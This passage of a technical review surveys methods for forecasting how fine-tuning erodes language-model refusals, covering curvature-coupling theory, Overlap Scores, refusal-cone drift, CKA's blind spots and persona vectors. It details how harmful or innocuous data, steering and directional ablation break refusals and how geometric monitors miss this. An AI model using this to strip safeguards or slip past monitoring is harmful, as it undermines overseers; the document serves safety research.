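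The third, called curvature coupling, is that the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace as training proceeds. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, which describes how the gradient changes when the weights move. The condition requires

$$\|F^{1/2} P H g\| \ge \gamma$$

for some positive $\gamma$. The vector $Hg$ gives the bend in the training path, and $F^{1/2}$ weights it by sensitivity.

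To see how the bend arises, imagine training as a continuous movement against the gradient. After a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg$$

The first term almost disappears when projected onto the sensitive subspace, but the second doesn't. Movement in sensitive directions is therefore about $\gamma t^2/2$ once weighted by sensitivity. Since damage is half the square of this weighted movement, it grows as

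$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

In the two-weight model, suppose the fine-tuning loss is $-a - ab$. Its gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so training at first moves only $a$, which is harmless. But once $a$ is positive, increasing $b$ also lowers the loss. Since $a$ grows roughly as $t$, $b$ increases at a rate of about $t$ and reaches about $t^2/2$. The damage, $4b^2$, therefore grows roughly as $t^4$. Doubling the training time from $t = 0.1$ to $t = 0.2$ increases the damage 16-fold, from about 0.0001 to 0.0016.

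A developer who measured the angle between the fine-tuning gradient and the sensitive subspace at the start of fine-tuning would find 90 degrees and predict no conflict.

It would also weaken training methods that project updates away from sensitive directions but compute those directions only once, on the starting model, as *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Sun and colleagues' experiments fit this prediction, since their projection preserved factual accuracy only when they kept recomputing its directions.

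### Gaps in the fourth-power result

The sensitive directions can also turn during training, and this can cancel the effect. Suppose the damage in the two-weight model is $4(b - a^2/2)^2$ instead of $4b^2$. The Fisher matrix at the start is the same, and all three parts of the condition still hold. But the harmless path now curves almost exactly as the training path does. At $t = 0.2$ the damage is about 0.00000016, 10,000 times smaller than with $4b^2$.

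The main theorem therefore doesn't hold as stated. An appendix also requires the sensitive subspace to rotate slowly compared with the curvature coupling, which would exclude this example. The proof drops an error term that grows as $t^3$, even though $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. A $t^4$ rate is still plausible when training starts orthogonal to the sensitive subspace, but the three conditions don't guarantee it.

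The Fisher formula also assumes that the starting model is optimal, so that no change could make it safer. Real chat models comply with some harmful requests, and training can improve them. Damage then has a first-order term, whose sign depends on whether the update points towards or away from safer behaviour. The formula omits this term, so like subspace overlap, it can't distinguish training that strengthens refusal from training that weakens it.

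The result also applies only to sufficiently smooth losses and to an early period of unspecified length. It describes continuous movement along the exact gradient, whereas developers train in separate steps on small batches of data. If the initial gradient has even a small component in the sensitive subspace, damage at first grows as $t^2$, and growth as $t^4$ can appear only later.

Nobody seems to have tested the rate directly. The researchers who proposed the condition didn't measure $\gamma$ in a language model because they think the curvature coupling takes too much computation. They reported that the Fisher matrix has only a few large eigenvalues, but they estimated it from 100 answers, which can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

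A direct test would measure the damage after each of the first few training steps. Guo and colleagues' run on 100 examples had about 25 steps, so measuring safety only at the end would miss the whole period the theorem describes.

### The Overlap Score

The same researchers tested a simpler prediction, that updates with a larger component in the sensitive subspace do more damage. For each weight matrix, they flattened the fine-tuning update $\Delta W$ into a vector and used a random projection $R$ to shorten it to 4,096 numbers. The Overlap Score is

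$$\text{OS} = (R\,\text{vec}(\Delta W))^\top F\,(R\,\text{vec}(\Delta W))$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix of the starting model, computed from safe answers and shortened with the same projection.

They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. A language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the average ratings.

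| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
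| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to those of the harmful answers, while the first three datasets scored much lower. The score therefore separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones.

The score didn't clearly flag the selected Alpaca examples, which an earlier study had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. These examples look like ordinary instructions but were about as damaging as the bad advice. The score also seems to have missed the mathematics data in Qwen, which scored low but raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42.

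Developers most need a warning in these cases. Someone who read the training data would notice the harmful answers and probably the bad advice too. The score would be more useful if it flagged datasets that look harmless, but it seems to have missed the clearest example.

The size of the update might explain some of the successes. Doubling $\Delta W$ without changing its direction quadruples the score, so datasets that change the model more will tend to score higher. Comparing the score with the squared length of the update would show whether the sensitive subspace improves the predictions.

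Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness, even though the ratings varied, from 1.10 to 4.89 for Llama. The researchers suggest that the starting model's Fisher matrix is less reliable because LoRA adds the new singular vectors that Shuttleworth and colleagues described to the weight matrices.

The researchers describe the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. It could give a warning before release, but not before training, because it requires the finished weight change. By then, a developer could instead give the model 520 harmful requests, which takes some computation but measures the damage directly.

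The experiment also doesn't test whether training curves into the sensitive subspace, because the finished update combines any overlap caused by curving with any that was there from the start. To separate the two, researchers would have to compute the score repeatedly during training and check whether it began near zero. Computing it after the first few steps would also show whether it can predict damage that hasn't happened yet.

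### Avoiding conflicting gradients

If overlap at the start caused most of the damage, avoiding it should protect the model. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. They used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the released chat model and two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000.

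For the version with 256 examples, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 54.2% after training on the selected data and to 83.0% after training on random data. The other two versions also did better with the selected data, but their attack success rates still rose above 50%. Another selection method gave mixed results and made the version with the most safety training slightly worse than random data did (70.6% compared with 63.4%).

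Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects the severity of the damage but isn't necessary for it. Their results are compatible with training that starts harmless and then curves into the sensitive subspace, but don't demonstrate this, because the least conflicting examples in a dataset can still conflict. A stricter test would remove the whole sensitive component from the first gradient and measure how much damage remained.

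### How the late layers use safety information

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognise harmful requests but disrupts the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal. They call this safety routing.

Part of the evidence comes from the Fisher information of each weight matrix. For safety, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for science questions. Extra safety training reduced the largest safety eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the largest safety eigenvalue 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, but raised the largest eigenvalue for science questions only 1.2-fold.

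If sensitivity changes this much, the starting model's Fisher matrix can be a poor guide to later training. But the loss of refusals may have caused some of the change, rather than resulted from it. Guo and colleagues computed the gradients for fixed refusal answers, which shrink as the model becomes more likely to give those answers. For a single choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the squared gradient a hundredfold, and lowering $p$ back to 0.9 restores it. This effect wouldn't explain why the eigenvalues rose only in the last layers while those in the middle layers kept falling.

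Guo and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by copying activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. They measured how much more likely the next token was to begin a refusal than an answer. Copying the last layer's output closed 96.9% of the gap between the two models. This was almost guaranteed, because only a final rescaling and readout come between that output and the next-token probabilities. The weaker effects of copying earlier layers are better evidence that late layers matter, but they are hard to interpret because the copying changed only one token position and later layers can still use information from the others.

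They also examined what each layer's activation would predict if the model stopped there. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended up stronger.

Recovery experiments suggest that safety information survives fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. This second result is weaker evidence, since even a model with little safety training might continue an apology with a refusal.

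*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also argues that safety behaviour survives fine-tuning. It reports that fine-tuned models preserve the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, regardless of the fine-tuning method. If so, some measurements taken before fine-tuning could remain useful even after the model stops refusing harmful requests.

Safety declined later with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. In the released Llama model, the attack success rate with LoRA was 2.4% after training on 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000. With full fine-tuning, it was 75.4% after 100 examples and 71.2% after 5,000. A forecast based on a short LoRA run could therefore make a dataset look much safer than it is.

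### Drift in the refusal region

Developers could also measure the geometry again as training proceeds. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, did this with refusal cones, the regions of directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found to control refusal. If the columns of $B_0$ and $B_t$ are orthonormal bases for the subspaces containing a $k$-dimensional cone before training and at time $t$, the drift is

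$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, so drift is 1 minus the average cosine of the principal angles. It is 0 if the subspaces are identical and 1 if they are orthogonal.

Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B by freezing its weights and training small modules that edit its activations. By the end of training, drift had reached 0.31 and the attack success rate had risen from 7% to 41%. If all the principal angles were equal, each would be about 46 degrees at that drift.

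RefusalGuard, their training method, adds a penalty for edits inside the original refusal subspace:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{geom}}\,\|P_{\text{ref}}\,\delta\|^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the edit to an activation, $P_{\text{ref}}$ projects onto the refusal subspace, and $\lambda_{\text{geom}}$ sets the strength of the penalty. Asif and Amiri average the penalty over tokens and sum it over layers. The table shows the results for different values of $\lambda_{\text{geom}}$.

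| Penalty strength | Drift | Attack success rate (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41 | 78.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 27 | 77.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17 | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 12 | 77.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 9 | 76.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7 | 74.9 |

At a strength of 0.1, the penalty prevented most of the increase in attack success rate and reduced usefulness by less than one percentage point. The comparison is good because only the penalty differs between the runs. The cone seems to have had just four dimensions, so the penalty had this effect by discouraging changes in a tiny part of the activation space.

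RefusalGuard also did well in other settings. After fine-tuning Llama on school mathematics, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests was 36.0% with LoRA and 3.5% with RefusalGuard, while accuracy in mathematics was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard. After training on 10 harmful examples, the attack success rates were 70.5% with LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard, but accuracy in mathematics was 9 points lower with RefusalGuard, a larger drop than in the first experiment.

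RefusalGuard computes the refusal subspace once and keeps it fixed, yet it works much better than the alignment instability theory would suggest. The frozen weights might explain this. The later layers keep processing activations in the same way, so the original refusal directions may stay relevant for longer than they would under full fine-tuning.

Drift tracked damage closely in these experiments. The run without the penalty had an attack success rate of 17% when its drift reached 0.13, and a run with a penalty ended at 17% with a drift of 0.15. This agreement between runs is stronger evidence of a link than drift and damage increasing together within one run.

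The same data show no sign of fourth-power growth. The attack success rate had risen by 10 points at checkpoint 200 and by 16 points at checkpoint 400. With fourth-power growth, the rise would have been 16 times as large at checkpoint 400 as at checkpoint 200. This isn't a strong test, because attack success rate is a different measure of damage and these checkpoints may come after the early period.

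Drift would be useful for forecasting if its value early in training predicted later damage. At checkpoint 100, drift was 0.07 in the run without the penalty and 0.03 in the run with it, and these runs ended with attack success rates of 41% and 12%, respectively. But their attack success rates already differed at checkpoint 100, at 11% and 8%. It would take many more runs to show that early drift predicts later damage better than an early safety test does.

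Asif and Amiri also don't report the drift between two cones found separately in the same unchanged model. The search for a cone can start from random vectors, so two searches may find different cones. Without knowing this baseline drift, it is hard to know how much drift should worry a developer.

### When drift and damage come apart

Training that makes a model safer can also rotate its refusal direction. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) compared two ways of preserving safety while training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Exposure mixes examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones into the training data, while distillation keeps the model's output scores on those examples close to the original model's.

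On Mistral, exposure lowered the attack success rate by an average of 51.1 points relative to the original model, while distillation lowered it by 5.4. Yet exposure rotated the refusal direction more. It also raised the refusal rate on a difficult set of harmless requests by 53.4 points. The rotation therefore accompanied a large change in behaviour, but its size couldn't be used to tell whether the model would refuse more or less.

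Ruellan and Benavides-Prado extracted a new refusal direction from Llama after training with exposure, but ablating it left most refusals in place. Extracting a new direction as training proceeds therefore doesn't guarantee that it still captures what controls refusal.

Damage can also occur while the geometry appears intact. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems, on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. They measured how far apart each model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were, relative to the spread within each group.

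In Granite Guardian, this separation fell to zero and refusals fell from 85% to 0%. But none of its answers to the harmful prompts contained harmful content either, and a separation of exactly zero suggests that the model stopped working altogether.

WildGuard's refusals fell from 7 to 1 of the 20 harmful prompts tested (35% to 5%), while its separation rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. A developer monitoring only the separation would have missed the loss of refusals.

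## Centered kernel alignment between fine-tuned models

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether prompts that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in another. It does not require extracting a direction. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for comparing neural networks.

### Computing CKA

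To compute CKA, researchers run both models on the same $n$ prompts and record one activation vector per prompt at a chosen layer. They put the vectors in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per prompt. The two models' vectors can have different dimensions.

The first step is to subtract each column's average, which gives the centred matrices $X_c$ and $Y_c$. The second is to compute a table of dot products between prompts for each model:

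$$K = X_c X_c^\top, \qquad L = Y_c Y_c^\top$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is large and positive if prompts $i$ and $j$ differ from the average in the same way, and negative if they differ from it in opposite ways. The last step compares the two tables:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine between the two tables, each flattened into one long vector. It can't be negative, because the numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of $X_c^\top Y_c$. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, but most researchers use this linear version.

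For example, suppose the first model's activations on three prompts are (3, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4). Their average is (2, 2), so the centred activations are (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (0, 2). Suppose the second model has the same first numbers, but its second number is always 2. Its centred activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0). The two tables are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

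The products of matching entries in $K$ and $L$ add up to 4. The squared entries sum to 40 for $K$ and 4 for $L$, so CKA is $4/\sqrt{160} \approx 0.32$.

### Changes that leave CKA the same

Rotating all of one model's activations doesn't affect CKA, because rotation preserves dot products. Multiplying them all by the same number doesn't either, because the number cancels when CKA is normalised. *POUR* (2025) gives short proofs of both. Adding the same vector to every activation also has no effect, because centring removes it.

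Stretching only some directions changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). A measure unaffected by any invertible linear map would treat almost all sets of activations as equivalent whenever there are more dimensions than prompts, which is common with language models. The drawback is that CKA, like the angle between two steering vectors, depends on how each direction is scaled.

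CKA's invariance to constant shifts is a serious problem for predicting conflict, because steering is a constant shift. If a developer adds the same steering vector to the activation for every prompt, CKA between the steered and unsteered activations at that layer is exactly 1. Yet the shift can make the model comply with many more harmful requests. CKA may fall below 1 in later layers, because they respond nonlinearly to the shift.

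Rotations can be just as harmful. Directional ablation subtracts each activation's refusal component once. Subtracting it twice reverses the component's sign, which is a reflection and so also preserves dot products. Later layers would then probably treat many harmful prompts as harmless and vice versa, but CKA at the edited layer would be 1.

CKA's invariances make sense when comparing networks trained separately, since the same coordinate can mean different things in each. Two models fine-tuned from the same base largely share their coordinates, and their later layers still respond to similar directions, so CKA discards information needed to predict which properties will conflict.

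### Comparing models and comparing changes

Let $B$ contain the base model's activations, and let $B + D_1$ and $B + D_2$ contain the activations of two fine-tuned versions. Researchers can compute CKA between the fine-tuned models' activations or between the changes $D_1$ and $D_2$.

To see the difference, suppose the base model's activations on four prompts are (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10). The first fine-tuning moves the first two activations outwards by 1, to (11, 0) and (−11, 0). The table shows four possible second fine-tunings. The last column gives the ordinary cosine between the two changes, with each change flattened into one long vector.

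| Second fine-tuning | CKA between models | CKA between changes | Cosine between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, same direction | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Same prompts, opposite direction | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |
| Same prompts, orthogonal direction | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Other two prompts, outwards | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

Two models fine-tuned from the same base always look similar under centered kernel alignment (CKA), mainly because they inherit most of their activations from that base. Their CKA is 0.98 both when the second fine-tuning reverses the effect of the first and when it affects different prompts. Whether two fine-tunings interfere depends on what each one changed, so testing for interference requires comparing those changes.

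Even that comparison gives 1 when the two changes are exactly opposite. Suppose each prompt $i$ moves by an amount $s_i$ along a unit vector $v$. With $\bar{s}$ as the average of these amounts, the table of dot products is

$$K_{ij} = (s_i - \bar{s})(s_j - \bar{s})$$

CKA between changes does not depend on the vector $v$, so reversing $v$ or replacing it with an orthogonal vector leaves CKA the same. CKA therefore measures whether two fine-tunings affect the same prompts in the same proportions, but conflict also depends on the directions in which they change the representations.

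If fine-tuning moves every prompt by the same vector, centring reduces the change to zero and CKA is undefined. The cosine in the last column keeps the sign and still works for constant shifts. It requires the two models to share coordinates, which models fine-tuned from the same base do at least approximately. I can't see a good reason to prefer CKA for this purpose.

### Large directions dominate the score

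In the three-prompt example, CKA was 0.32 when the second model lost the variation in the second number. If it instead loses the variation in the first, its activations are (2, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 4), and CKA is 0.95. Yet the model can no longer tell the first two prompts apart at that layer, which would matter a great deal if one was harmful and the other harmless.

The scores differ because the activations vary more in the second number. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along the activations' principal components (the orthogonal directions that account for most of their variation), then deleting component $j$ gives

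$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\lambda_j^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

CKA squares the variances, so small components have very little effect on the score. If activations varied equally along 100 directions and refusal was one of them, ablating it would leave CKA at 0.995. Refusal would have more effect if half the prompts were harmful and half harmless, so the score depends heavily on which prompts researchers use.

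Older experiments found this problem in a real language model, BERT. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of the components before CKA showed a bigger difference than it does between two models trained from different random seeds. By then, a simple classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from the activations had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy (guessing would give 50%).

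Ding and colleagues also tested how well similarity measures track differences in behaviour. In each test, they took the most accurate model or layer as a reference and measured how dissimilar each of the others was from it. They then correlated this dissimilarity with the gap in accuracy. The table compares CKA with Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

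| What varied | Accuracy tested | Rank correlation, CKA | Rank correlation, Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Reading sentiment from activations | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Reading sentiment from activations | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading inference questions | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Questions about antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 |
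| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Questions about numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The third test is the closest to a forecast of side effects. It used 100 models fine-tuned on the same data from the same starting point, and took activations from ordinary questions rather than the misleading ones. CKA still partly predicted how the models would do on the misleading questions. But the reference was always the best model, so any difference in performance from it was a loss. A forecaster wouldn't know in advance which of two models was better.

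### When CKA and behaviour come apart

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) recorded an image classifier's last-layer activations on 10,000 images, then moved the activations for one class further from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and edited activations fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier classified both sets with over 90% accuracy.

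Moving a single image far enough had a similar effect. Their theorem implies that CKA approaches $\sqrt{100}/9{,}999 \approx 0.001$ as the image moves away, if the activations effectively vary in 100 dimensions and the image started at a typical distance from the average. In a language model, a few prompts with unusually large activations could dominate the score in the same way.

Davari and colleagues then trained a classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. When they made all the layers look similar or all look different, accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.9% to between 85.4% and 85.5%. They could even make a chart of the scores resemble a carrot or a sword. They acknowledge that such changes, which they made deliberately, don't necessarily arise in ordinary use. They recommend particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many models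 downloaded from the internet.

High CKA can be equally misleading. In the same study, the early layers of a classifier trained on correct labels had high CKA with the early layers of both an untrained network and a network trained on random labels. Similar images probably produce similar activations in almost any network, even before training, which raises the score.

A small change in CKA with a large change in behaviour is the more dangerous case for forecasting conflict. Kalb and Beyerer observed this in networks that label every pixel of an image (*Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, 2022). They trained a network on 15 kinds of object and then on five more. In the second stage, any of the original objects that appeared in the training images were labelled as background.

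The functional effect was measured by feeding the updated network's activations at one layer into the remaining layers of the old network. With two training methods designed to prevent forgetting, the old network still reached about 90% of its original score with activations from the later layers of the encoder, the first part of the network. A few layers further on, in the decoder, the score dropped sharply, although CKA showed only a minor change there.

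The network's predictions explain the drop. Given activations up to one decoder layer, the old network still recognised people and bicycles, but given those from the next layer, it labelled both as background. This resembles Guo and colleagues' explanation of how fine-tuning breaks refusals, in which the model still detects harmful requests but its late layers no longer trigger a refusal. If that explanation is right, CKA could easily understate the damage to safety.

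*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also compared CKA with this kind of functional test on image classifiers. It reports that the two can differ significantly and that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning. We therefore can't tell from a CKA of 0.9 how much behaviour has changed.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 similarity measures on six tests, using 14 types of network and seven datasets. Two tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four check whether it can identify known differences between models, such as reliance on a misleading shortcut. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reruns the benchmark with new measures and describes performance as "very task-dependent". Because performance varies by task and the benchmark doesn't include conflicts between alignment properties,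 a measure's success on one of these tests is weak evidence that it would predict such conflicts.

### Small sets of prompts inflate CKA

CKA can be close to 1 for completely unrelated activations if there are few prompts and many dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for random data. When both models have $P$ dimensions and researchers use $N$ prompts, it simplifies to

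$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.95 for 200 prompts, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.29 for 10,000. Many tests of refusal use only a few hundred prompts. The inflation would be smaller for real activations that vary in fewer dimensions. For example, 200 prompts and 50 effective dimensions would give about 0.20.

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables, where each prompt's dot product with itself is large and positive in both models. Debiased CKA removes these entries and corrects the remaining sums. Murphy and colleagues tested it by comparing image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same images. When the recordings were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA hardly changed, while debiased CKA was about zero.

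Debiased CKA estimates can be slightly negative because of sampling error. The true value can't be below zero, so a negative estimate doesn't indicate conflict.

The correction leaves some bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased. They study an alternative that does have an unbiased estimator, the squared distance between the two tables without normalisation. The upper limit on this estimator's variance shrinks as researchers sample more prompts and neurons, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. But this measure also can't distinguish a change from its exact opposite, because the distance between them is zero.

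The debiased estimator can also underestimate similarity. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that this happens when researchers record only a few of a system's neurons. The problem mainly affects brain recordings, because researchers can record all of a language model's activations.

A simple check for any of these measures is to randomly shuffle one model's activations across prompts and recompute the score many times to find the score expected by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that correcting CKA in this way closely matches the debiased formula. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) found that debiased CKA between shuffled pairs was no more than 0.00054 with 25,000 samples and at most 2,048 dimensions.

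### What changes most and what matters most

Even a good estimate of how much a layer changed doesn't show whether the change matters. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) examined this in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, each fine-tuned on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

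They used edge attribution patching to estimate which parts of a model matter for a task. They corrupted each input, for example by masking the words that reveal a review's sentiment, and recorded how this changed the signal along each connection between components such as attention heads. Multiplying that change by the gradient of the model's task score estimates how much the score would change if only that connection carried the corrupted signal. They kept the 400 connections with the largest estimates.

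Replacing those signals to check the estimates reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The method therefore finds connections that matter more than average, but random ones also matter a lot.

The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these weren't generally the layers where attention patterns changed most during fine-tuning. Representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA between the original and fine-tuned models was about 0.7 to 0.9. A developer who used changes in attention or CKA to decide which layers to protect could therefore choose the wrong ones.

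Small changes in early layers can accumulate in the residual stream, so low CKA in the last layers doesn't mean that fine-tuning changed the weights there most.

Li, Sen and colleagues also tested whether shared components predict interference. For 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks per model, they measured how much the two tasks' top 400 connections overlapped and how much fine-tuning on the first task damaged performance on the second. They report a positive correlation between the two measures in all four models (0.5 in GPT-2 Small).

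There are two reasons to be cautious about this correlation. First, the sizes of the listed performance changes, regardless of direction, are almost uncorrelated with overlap in GPT-2 Small and somewhat negatively correlated with it in Llama-2-7B, so the reported correlations must depend on which changes were gains and which were losses. Second, the 24 pairs come from only six datasets, so they aren't independent.

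Overlap alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning on one task helps or hurts performance on another. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two translation datasets overlapped by 32.5%, and fine-tuning on one improved performance on the other by 77%. A sentiment dataset and a translation dataset overlapped by 34.25%, but fine-tuning on sentiment reduced translation performance by 99%. Predicting these opposite outcomes would require knowing how similar the tasks were.

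The best evidence that shared components contribute to the damage comes from an intervention by Li, Sen and colleagues, who froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine combinations of model and tasks, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

However, freezing any large part of a model might limit the damage. The experiment compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning rather than with freezing equally many random components. It also reports the effect only on the second task. If the model learned the first task less well, part of the benefit would come from training it less. The experiment makes shared components a plausible cause of interference but doesn't isolate their contribution.

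### Where CKA is useful

No published study seems to have used CKA between the effects of two fine-tunings to predict a conflict between alignment properties. The closest design may be in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026), which gives attention heads a conflict score before safety training and tests whether the score correlates with the capability lost per unit of safety gained. To test CKA in the same way, researchers could fine-tune one base model separately for each property, compute debiased CKA between the resulting changes, and check whether it predicts the result of training for both properties together. They should include the ordinary cosine between the changes as a baseline, because it is just as easy to compute and its sign shows whether the changes point in similar or opposing directions.

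CKA is better suited to finding where a model changed. In Kalb and Beyerer's networks, both CKA and the functional test showed that the first few layers stayed nearly the same, so the researchers could concentrate on the later ones. High CKA between two layers means that they "preserve similar representational geometry" (*No Free Efficiency*, 2026), not that they are identical.

CKA can also compare models of different widths, for which the cosine between activations isn't defined. A developer could use it to find the layers in a new model that correspond to those where an older model's refusals broke down. The developer would then need a measure that is sensitive to direction to test whether a particular fine-tuning weakens refusals at those layers.

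## Projections and gradients computed from the training data

Subspace overlap and CKA between fine-tuned models require finished training runs. Developers can instead run the training data through the starting model to estimate how it would change the model, while they can still revise the data. This is also a narrower task than predicting conflict from the angle between two properties. "Helpfulness" can mean many things, and its angle with refusal depends on which examples researchers contrast, whereas a dataset is one specific way of changing a model.

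### Projecting answers onto a trait

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as dishonesty or sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Researchers extract each vector by prompting a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and contrasting the activations (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026).

To screen a dataset, they run its answers through the starting model and average the activations. They do the same with the answers that the model itself gives to the same prompts. If $v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, the projection difference is

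$$\Delta P = v \cdot (\bar{h}_{\text{data}} - \bar{h}_{\text{own}})$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{data}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{own}}$ are the two averages. A positive value predicts that training will strengthen the trait, and a negative value predicts that it will weaken it.

The subtraction matters because training a model on answers it would give anyway teaches it little. Suppose the answers in a dataset of film dialogue have an average projection of 4.0 on the dishonesty vector, and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 3.9. The answers in a customer service dataset average 2.0, and the model's own average 0.5. The customer service data should change the model more, because its difference is 1.5 and the film dialogue's is only 0.1, even though the film dialogue has the higher projection.

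The expression in brackets is a difference-in-means vector, so $\Delta P$ compares two such vectors, one for the data and one for the trait. Unlike a cosine, it increases as the data differ more from the model's usual behaviour. But $\Delta P$ depends on how researchers extracted the persona vector, just as cosines between steering vectors do.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifted a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. That shift is only known after training, so forecasting the trait beforehand requires predicting the shift from the training data.

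### Wrong answers as a test

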